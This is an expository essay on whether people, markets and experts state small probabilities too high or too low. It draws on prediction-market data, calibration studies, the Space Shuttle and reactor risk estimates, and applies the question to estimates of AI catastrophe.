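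Forecasts with longer horizons take even longer to check. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, which are both rare in any one year. The last questions could not be resolved until 2022.

### What the view implies for AI

If skilled forecasters' small probabilities are roughly right, then superforecasters' low estimates of AI catastrophe deserve weight. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 2%, compared with 12% for the AI experts. The superforecasters' estimates can deserve weight even if they don't know more about machine learning, because they have a record of weighing evidence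 on unfamiliar subjects, they usually start from how often similar things have happened, and unlike most other participants in IARPA's tournaments they did not ruin their scores with extreme forecasts.

It is harder to say how much weight superforecasters' estimates deserve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and the experts who gave higher estimates in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated some of the progress in AI. A forecaster's general record is a reason to take an estimate seriously, but it can't settle a dispute with someone whose record on the same questions is just as good.

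The superforecasters' 2% is also near the bottom of the range that the Good Judgment Project could test, and their median for human extinction caused by AI, about 0.4%, is below it. The project's forecasts had an average horizon of 76 days, compared with 78 years for the AI estimates. If AI resembles the subjects on which superforecasters earned their reputation, their record makes it plausible that an estimate of 2% corresponds to a true chance of no more than a few percent. For extinction, their record doesn't help us choose between 0.1% and 1%, although the expected number of deaths is ten times as high at 1%.

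## The case that small probabilities are usually stated too high

Gamblers, traders and people answering surveys tend to overestimate small probabilities. Their bets, prices or answers often imply a chance of several percent for events that almost never happen. Economists have measured this in betting for decades. Psychologists have found that people overestimate rare causes of death and sometimes write "50%" when they have no idea. Ordinary volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were an exception, setting their smallest forecasts too low. But if overestimation is general, a survey median of 5% for a catastrophe may mean little more than "possible but unlikely".

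### Why cheap bets lose money

At the racetrack, bets on outsiders lose a larger share of the stake on average than bets on favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. In 1977 the economist Mukhtar Ali analysed more than 20,000 horse races and found that bettors overestimated outsiders' chances of winning and underestimated those of favourites.

The same pattern appears on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers 313,972 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees, while buyers above 50 cents made a small profit. Large percentage losses can come from small pricing errors. For example, a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time is overpriced by only two percentage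 points, but its buyers lose 40% of their stake on average. By comparison, a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time is underpriced by three points and earns its buyers only about 3%.

Buyers of the cheapest contracts on Kalshi lose money partly because the lowest price is one cent. Even if everyone knows that an event has a one in 1,000 chance, anyone who buys at one cent loses 90% on average. The whole-percent scale in forecasting tournaments can't express a chance that small either.

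Economists disagree about the rest. One explanation is that people misjudge the chances and treat unlikely outcomes as likelier than they are. Bürgi and colleagues built a model to see how much misjudgement the Kalshi losses require. In the model, the average trader's belief about an event with true chance *π* is

*π* + *β*(0.5 − *π*),

so a positive *β* pulls beliefs towards one half. With *β* at 0.09 and moderate disagreement among traders, the model matches the losses of both the traders who post offers and those who accept them. With *β* at zero, it wrongly predicts that traders who post offers profit most on the cheapest contracts. The researchers call the required bias modest, and in percentage points it is. For an event with a true chance of 1%, though, the formula gives an average belief of 5.4%, more than five times too high. It never gives an average below 4.5%, however rare the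 event, but that is a consequence of drawing a straight line, and nobody measured it.

Bettors may instead judge the chances correctly and enjoy the risk. Someone who knows that a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time may buy it anyway for the thrill of a twentyfold payout, as people buy lottery tickets. If so, the price is too high but the buyer's stated probability would be accurate, and the longshot bias would not be evidence about the accuracy of forecasts.

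Fees and tied-up money can also keep the prices of cheap contracts too high. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged people who accepted an offer about 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) dollars per contract, where *P* is the price. That comes to 6.7% of the cost of a 5-cent contract and 0.4% of the cost of a 95-cent one. Tied-up money matters more when the deadline is far off. If an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year and a trader could earn 5% interest elsewhere, the trader will pay at most 0.99/1.05 dollars, or 94 cents, for a contract that pays a dollar at the end of the year if the event doesn't happen. A contract on the event can therefore trade at 5 cents without giving any well-informed trader a reason to push the price down. With the same 1% chance and a deadline ten years away, the price could stay as high as 39 cents, unless the market pays interest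 on deposits.

Page and Clemen found evidence of this effect on an older market, InTrade, where longshots were overpriced long before the deadline but not close to it. The effect cannot fully explain the losses on Kalshi, because Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the last ten days before closing and still found heavy losses.

### Polymarket below 10 cents

A much larger data set gives a weaker result. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades made on Polymarket by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have returned if the buyer had held it until the market resolved.

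Contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 19.3% when the researchers pooled all the money spent, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. When they gave each contract equal weight, the loss was 6.3%. When they grouped contracts by event, such as all the candidates in one election, and gave each event equal weight, the purchases gained 4.1%. Longshot buyers had worse returns on events with many contracts and on events that attracted the most longshot money.

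Returns also overstate the error in probability. Buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents for these cheap contracts, which paid out about 0.94% of the time, so the pooled price was about a quarter too high. When each contract counts equally, cheap contracts won slightly more often than their prices implied, by 0.24 percentage points, even though buyers lost money on average. For example, if 1-cent contracts never win and 8-cent contracts win 10% of the time, the average price across equal numbers of each is half a point too low, but a buyer who spends the same amount on each kind loses 37.5%.

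Results also differ by subject, as the returns on purchases below 10 cents show.

| Subject | Each contract counts equally | All money pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Crypto | −15% | −13% |
| Culture | −26% | −19% |
| Technology | −21% | −19% |
| Finance | −3% | −72% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |

Sports is the clearest exception, and it has more contracts than any other subject. This is some evidence against the idea that people generally overrate small chances, since they should then do so in sports too.

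Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested the usual explanations and found none sufficient. Prices below one half were generally too high and those above it too low, as expected if traders misjudge probabilities, but the largest errors were in the middle of the scale. Contracts in the band starting at 35 cents won about 6 points less often than their prices implied, while errors for contracts priced below 10 cents were at most about half a point. Fees did not explain the losses, which also occurred in markets without fees. Tied-up money did not explain them either. Some events let traders use one deposit to back several mutually exclusive outcomes, which should make overpriced longshots easier to sell, but losses were larger in those events.

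To test whether a taste for risk was the explanation, the researchers picked out the tenth of accounts that had most strongly tended to buy longshots. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases and lost 22.0%, against 20.3% for everyone else. The researchers took this as evidence against the idea that a group of risk-lovers bears the losses. But habitual and occasional buyers pay the same prices, so they would lose at similar rates even if risk-lovers had set those prices, which weakens the test.

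### The same price at different times

Whether prediction markets overprice or underprice longshots depends on the subject and the time left. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured this with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and period, Le estimated a slope that converts the log-odds of the price into the log-odds of the actual frequency. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, so longshots are too expensive, and a slope below 1 means the opposite. The table applies Le's Kalshi slopes to a contract that costs 10 cents.

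| Subject | Slope in the last hour | Implied chance | Slope more than a month out | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 5.0% | 1.73 | 2.2% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 8.2% | 1.74 | 2.1% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 10.2% | 1.36 | 4.8% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 10.8% | 1.20 | 6.7% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 18.0% | 1.37 | 4.7% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 14.4% | 0.96 | 10.8% |

These conversions are approximate because they omit the constant in Le's formula that allows for a general tilt towards "yes" or "no". The slopes are also uncertain because Le estimates that about half of their variation is noise. The most reliable finding is that political prices are too close to 50% on both platforms. More than a month before the deadline, longshots are overpriced in every subject except entertainment. But Le used only prices between 5 and 95 cents, so the study gives no direct evidence on probabilities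 of 1% or less.

The error can change quickly as a market nears its deadline. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers bets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Contracts at 10 cents or less were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points 48 hours before the usual time of the peak, but slightly underpriced three to nine hours before it. Favourites had a larger error and were overpriced by about 10 points six hours before the peak.

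In sport, by contrast, longshots became overpriced late in the game. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that Kalshi prices for basketball, baseball and ice hockey matched results closely during most of a game, but that cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied in the last ten minutes. The gap was widest in ice hockey, where contracts at 10 to 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that traders were paying to insure losing positions, but could not rule out other causes, such as poorly informed traders arriving late. Moshrefi also found that parlays, single bets that several teams will all win, cost more than the product of the separate prices, even when those prices were accurate. The markup grew with the number of teams.

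Traders also seem to like betting that things will happen. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) used 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders systematically overbet "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". A longshot is usually a "yes" bet, so this preference would raise its price even if no one misjudged small probabilities.

Even a price that is reliably too high is only indirect evidence about beliefs, so researchers have to ask people what they think the chances are. The economist Charles Manski showed that if traders stake everything they have on their preferred side, a price *p* is consistent with an average belief anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². At 5 cents, the range is 0.25% to 9.75%.

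### Causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. Participants overestimated rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones, such as diabetes and stomach cancer. Their estimates rose with the true figures but covered a much narrower range. They judged that homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which actually killed roughly eleven times as many.

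Dramatic deaths get more news coverage than quiet ones, which helps explain why people overestimated deaths from homicide and tornadoes. Coverage doesn't explain all of the error, because people also overestimated rare causes that weren't dramatic. Uncertainty alone can also lead to overestimates. Botulism killed about two Americans a year, so a guess could be too low by about two at most but too high by thousands. Similarly, an estimate of a probability near zero can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

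The reference figure also affected the estimates. The researchers told some participants that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and others that electrocution killed 1,000. The second group generally gave lower estimates for the other causes. People seem to have known roughly which causes were more common, and to have based the scale of their estimates on the figure they were given.

### When "50%" means "no idea"

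Some high answers to probability questions may only mean "I don't know." Surveys often produce a spike of answers at exactly 50%, and Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, traced much of it to people who use "fifty-fifty" in this everyday sense. The spike was larger when respondents had to come up with a number themselves than when they chose from a numbered scale.

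A few people who answer 50% to mean "no idea" can dominate an average. If 15% of respondents do this and the other 85% say 1%, the mean is 8.4%. The median stays at 1%, which is one reason to prefer medians for rare events. But these answers can also raise the median when the other answers are spread out. If a fifth of a sample answers this way, removing those people lowers the median to what had been the 40th percentile.

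Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Nobody has established how many of the higher answers meant "no idea". Language models also tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, whereas people asked for a range of values usually make it too narrow.

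### Percentages and odds

In a side experiment to the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. When people answered in percent, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds of the form "1 in X", with examples of unlikely events to guide them, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

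The public's apparent place in the debate depends on which of its two estimates is used, 5% or 1 in 15 million. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in the tournament put the chance of extinction from all causes at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The public's 5% looks like agreement with the experts, while its 1 in 15 million would make extinction about 45 times less likely than being killed by lightning in one's lifetime.

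A reader commenting on the announcement called the result strong evidence of anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to drift towards whatever numbers they have in mind. A percent scale brings to mind the numbers from 1 to 99, while odds bring to mind lotteries. The reader added that "0.1%" feels like a low estimate and "1 in a thousand" like a high one, although they are equal, and asked whether the tournament's own risk estimates were partly due to the percent format.

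An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the team had thought about framing effects when designing the tournament but had spent little time on this one, and that the size of the effect surprised them. The employee expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had considered views on the risks and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities. The employee added that small probabilities were "very little studied" and that the institute had begun a project on them.

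The reader accepted that the effect was probably smaller for experts, but pointed out that even a much smaller effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, the superforecasters' 1% would become 1 in 100,000 and the experts' 6% would become about 1 in 170,000. Both estimates would then be far below the figures people quote when arguing that extinction deserves attention. The experiment did not test either group.

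It also changed two things at once, since the people who answered in odds also saw examples. Another reader thought the examples had caused most of the difference and offered a small bet on it. That reader proposed a replication in which one group would answer in percent after seeing tiny figures, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 0.00001% chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The other group would answer in odds after seeing larger figures, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. The first group should give lower answers if the examples matter more, and the second group should if the format does. It is plausible that examples have an effect, because a single reference figure shifted people's estimates in the causes-of-death study.

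### What the view implies for AI

Many surveys about AI catastrophe ask for a percentage, and headline answers are often 5% or 10%. On this view, some respondents start with a verbal judgement, such as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and turn it into the nearest number that feels small, which on a scale from 0 to 100 is often 1, 5 or 10. Someone with the same opinion might have written 1 in 10,000 on a form that asked for odds. A reader who multiplies 5% by eight billion lives to decide how much to spend on prevention is treating a loose expression as a measurement.

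It is very hard to determine how large the discount should be. Le's slope for political contracts more than a month from their deadline, one of the largest corrections in the market data, would turn a stated 10% into 2.2% and a stated 5% into about 0.6%. The correction from the odds experiment would turn 5% into 1 in 15 million. There is little reason to expect either correction to apply to AI researchers' estimates. Market prices reflect fees, traders' taste for risk and the cost of waiting, none of which affects a survey answer, and the experiment asked members of the public a question that few of them had studied. The discount is easiest to defend for quick answers from the public, and hardest for a specialist who reached 10% by working through an argument and would give 1 in 10 if asked for odds.

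The experiment shows that the answer format changes people's estimates, but not which format is right. The lower median, 1 in 15 million, is also doubtful. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction over 78 years. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their risk from natural causes may be much smaller. But 1 in 15 million is less than a thousandth of the mammal rate, and it has to cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI as well as natural causes. Respondents who gave that figure had probably not worked out a lower risk than those who answered 5%. They may have held the same vague opinion, in which case neither median is a good estimate of the chance of extinction.

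## The case that small probabilities are usually stated too low

When people are nearly sure of something, they are wrong far more often than they expect. Psychologists have found this since the 1960s by asking students, scientists and military officers for ranges or odds. A person who is nearly sure of one answer gives a small probability to all the others, so on this evidence small probabilities are usually too low. Calculated risks can also be too low, because a calculation that gives one in a million can contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is usually much larger than one in a million.

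### Ranges that miss the truth

Someone unsure of a figure can give a range for it, from a 1st percentile, which they think the true value has only a 1% chance of falling below, to a 99th percentile, which they think it has only a 1% chance of exceeding. If such ranges are well calibrated, 2% of true values will fall outside them. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969), Alpert and Raiffa reported that when they asked students for these ranges on quantities such as annual egg production in the United States, more than 40% of the true values fell outside.

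Asking for wider ranges hardly helped. A group that gave the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles should have missed 0.2% of the time but missed 40%. Another group gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values and missed 38%. The students seem to have given much the same range whatever probability they were supposed to leave outside it. Their middle ranges were also too narrow. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, quotes Alpert and Raiffa's finding that twice as many true values fell outside the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile as inside it, when the split should have been equal. Training reduced the misses at the extremes from 34% to 19%, still almost ten times the correct rate.

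Researchers have also tested experts on their own subjects. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities a study needs and for test quantities whose true values the researchers know or will soon learn. Agencies have used it to study nuclear safety, volcanoes, food poisoning and melting ice sheets. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 of these studies, in which 530 experts assessed 580 test quantities.

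The method tests the hypothesis that each expert is accurate. For an accurate expert, 10% of the true values should fall outside the stated ranges, half on each side, and the rest should divide evenly around the median. On ten questions, such an expert should miss about one and has a 1.3% chance of missing four or more. About three quarters of the 530 experts failed this test at the usual 5% level. Some failed because their medians were consistently too high or too low, so the figure overstates how many gave ranges that were too narrow. It does show that most specialists' stated uncertainty was unreliable in some way.

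Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002) report in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* that ranges meant to contain 90% of true values usually contain only 40% to 60% of them, so 40% to 60% fall outside instead of 10%. One of their examples comes from a study by Cooke on the risk that space debris poses to crewed spacecraft. An expert estimated how many radar-tracked objects had entered orbit in each of 26 years. Twelve of the true values fell below the expert's range and six above it, when only two or three in all should have fallen outside.

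Experts differ greatly, however. Cooke says in the magazine Resources that some experts' 90% ranges contain the true value less than 10% of the time, while others' are entirely reliable. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 ranges from Cooke's earlier data and found significant differences between studies, experts and questions. A single correction for all experts would therefore be too large for some and too small for others. Clemen and Lichtendahl estimated a correction from the seven experts in the debris study. If a new expert on the same subject gave a range of 400 to 500, their model would widen it to 38 to 1,202.

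Experts who all call an accident nearly impossible may share a mistake, so their agreement is little reassurance. Cooke's collection has since grown to 107 panels. In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Cooke examined 40 of the larger ones and found that agreement does not predict how well a panel performs. Experts who caught and missed the same values as their colleagues tended to be the better ones in panels whose members were mostly accurate, and the worse ones in panels whose members were mostly inaccurate.

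Combining experts' full distributions does better than relying on one expert. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the combined distribution spreads from 0 to 11, which allows for the fact that at least one of them is wrong. Cooke and colleagues found that such combinations, with equal weight for every expert, were about as statistically accurate as a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be. But their data only test the 5% chance that experts gave to each tail, so they don't directly test a stated chance of 0.1%.

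### Odds of a thousand to one

*Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977) tested much smaller probabilities. Participants saw pairs of causes of death, chose the one that killed more Americans, and gave the odds that they were right. Odds have no upper limit, so participants could express degrees of near-certainty. Their odds matched the results fairly well up to about 3 to 1, but accuracy barely rose beyond that. Participants who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right about 73% of the time. Those who gave 1,000 to 1 were right about 80% of the time, so they were wrong about once in five answers instead of once in a thousand. Even at a million to one, about one answer in ten was wrong.

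To check whether people had misunderstood odds, the researchers gave a new group a 20-minute lecture on odds and a chart for converting them to probabilities, but the errors remained. Most participants also agreed to bet money at the odds they had given. The researchers suggested that people treat memory as an accurate recording, when they are often reconstructing an answer from fragments. Someone who remembers many news reports of murders can feel certain that murder kills more people than suicide, without noticing that this is an inference.

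Quiz questions like these can exaggerate the problem, because uneven news coverage can mislead nearly everyone about causes of death. Clemen and Lichtendahl note that experts are better calibrated on the kind of question they meet in their work. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who get quick feedback as weather forecasters do, show little or no overconfidence. But people who estimate the chance of a reactor accident or an engineered pandemic get hardly any feedback, so their calibration may be closer to that of the quiz participants than to that of the weather forecasters.

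### National security officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries. They were at four training institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Participants estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

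| Official's judgement | Share of statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% chance | 32% |
| 80% chance | 55% |
| 90% chance | 57% |
| 95% chance | 62% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |

When officials gave a probability of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement.

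The officials also leaned towards saying "yes". Friedman wrote some questions in two opposite versions, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the reverse, and asked each half of a group one version. The average answers to the two versions should add up to at most 100%, but they added up to 110%. This tendency adds about five points, on average, to the probability of whatever a question describes. It probably explains why the officials' errors were smaller at 10% than at 90%. People may therefore imply a higher risk of a particular disaster when asked for the chance that it will happen than when asked for the chance that it will be avoided.

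It is harder to say how far these results apply to rare events. The officials answered quickly, without research or colleagues, and most of the questions were about facts. Their 2,546 judgements about future events were even more overconfident, but analysts who work carefully can do much better. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. Many statements in a survey like this are true, while nearly all the disasters people can imagine fail to happen in any given year. So although statements given a 10% chance in the survey were true 32% of the time, the same may not hold for a list of possible disasters.

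Two minutes of reading about earlier groups' overconfidence improved the officials' average score from 0.291 to 0.274, mostly because they moved their answers towards 50%. That adjustment helps people who are too sure about defence budgets, but it would be a bad rule for estimating the risk of an asteroid impact.

### The Space Shuttle

Engineers can check early risk estimates for a new machine against its later flight record. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, described both estimates in an appendix to its report. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

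NASA lost two of the Shuttle's 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers'. Two losses are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, about 0.2% per flight, is almost 200 times the managers' figure. NASA's own later analysis put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones.

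The managers would have made a better estimate from past failure rates. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring the risk a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman asked whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

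The Shuttle case therefore supports the view that small probabilities are stated too low, but only for some of the people who estimated them. The engineers, who knew the machine best, were about right, while the managers, who had a launch schedule to keep, gave a figure that was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Nuclear core damage

The nuclear industry's estimates came from much more careful work. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team listed the chains of events that could melt a reactor's core, such as a broken pipe followed by a failed pump, and estimated the probability of each step. Multiplying the probabilities along each chain and adding the results gave a core melt probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

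A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A reactor at Chernobyl melted down in 1986, as did three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, and the world's power reactors have now run for about that many. Five reactors have melted down in three separate accidents, so the observed rate is three times the estimate if we count accidents and five times if we count reactors. This is weak evidence, because three or more accidents would happen about 8% of the time if the expected number were one. The comparison also applies the estimate beyond the two American plants the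 study analysed, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with very different safety features. American reactors alone have had one partial meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, when the estimate implied a quarter of one.

Fukushima's reactors were similar to those at one of the two American plants, and the accident there shows how such calculations go wrong. The tsunami knocked out almost all of the backup power at once. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, both fail about one time in 1,000.

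Rasmussen's method still had value. The study identified small leaks and operator mistakes as major sources of risk, which is roughly what happened at Three Mile Island. Its estimate of the risk of core damage seems to have been too low by a factor of about three to five, a much smaller error than the Shuttle's managers made.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very low calculated risks tend to be too low. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, and these two cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up:

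P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(*X*|*A*) for the probability of *X* given *A*, this gives

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

The report supplies only P(*X*|*A*). Suppose this is one in a million, the chance of a flaw is 1%, and the risk if there is a flaw is also 1%. Then

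P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated risk. Nearly all of the total comes from the second term. Improving the calculation until it gives one in a billion would leave the answer at one in 10,000, because the chance of a flaw would be the same. And if the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 100 to 1 that the calculation had been flawed.

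The correction matters only near the ends of the scale. A calculated 10% would become 9.9% with the same chance of a flaw and the same risk if there is one. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than calculated. They reply that when the calculated risk is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. The same reasoning lowers the probability when a calculation makes an event almost certain.

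A 1% chance of a serious flaw looks reasonable for a long argument, given the error rates found in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers escape retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know that a mistake can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying, though few of these would overturn a conclusion.

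An argument can be wrong in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using physics that did not yet include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. If an argument has a 99% chance of being right in each of these three ways, it has only about a 97% chance of being right in all of them.

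The formula would have improved the estimate NASA's managers made. Suppose they had given their own reasoning a 90% chance of being right, and had used the 1 in 50 failure rate of earlier rockets in case it was wrong. Their estimate would have risen from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 500. That is still too low, but much closer to the rate at which Shuttles were lost.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues wrote their paper while CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider. Some critics feared that its collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that converted the planet into more strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing more energetic collisions on the Moon and elsewhere for billions of years without such a disaster.

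An earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, had relied on the same kind of argument. One analysis put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk. The machine had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people could only look back from a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original estimate.

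Ord and colleagues calculated how safe the new collider would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster could be no more than about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no good reason to be so confident, and called for more analysis before the machine started.

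Ord and colleagues also praised the structure of a safety study by two physicists, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. The physicists argued first that any black holes would evaporate almost at once, and second that if they did not, cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stayed inside the Earth. Third, they argued that black holes able to eat the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars, which are known to live a long time. Each argument covers part of the risk that would remain if the one before it failed. Independent arguments are the best remedy Ord and colleagues offer, because all of them must fail before the catastrophe becomes plausible.

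The collider has produced collisions since 2009 without harm. That would have been the most likely result even if the risk had been 1 in 1,000, so it does not settle whether the calculation was sound.

### The risk given a flaw is a guess

The weakest part of the argument is P(*X*|not *A*), the risk if the calculation is flawed. The worked example used 1%, which was a guess. With a 1% chance of a flaw and a calculated risk of one in a million, the total risk depends almost entirely on that guess.

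| Risk if the calculation is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A critic can fairly object that the formula replaces a small calculated probability with a made-up one. A mistake in a safety report does not make the danger real, and finding one in the argument about black holes would not be evidence that the collider could make a dangerous one. Ord and colleagues concede that the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest term to estimate, and that people have very little idea what value to give it. Their case rests on the burden of proof, since anyone who wants to rely on an estimate of one in a million needs a reason to think that the risk would also be tiny if the argument were flawed.

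That reply is strong when past cases can supply the missing number, as earlier rockets could for the Shuttle, but weaker for events with no precedent, where people may disagree by a factor of thousands. Taken without limit, it would also rule out harmless acts, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when there is no plausible way for an act to cause disaster, *not* doing it is equally likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. This resolves the pencil case, but it leaves open how plausible a mechanism must be before the risk counts.

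Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Some very small probabilities can be credible despite this kind of doubt, such as a one in many millions chance of winning a lottery, because people built the machine that draws the numbers and have watched it work many times.

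### What the view implies for AI

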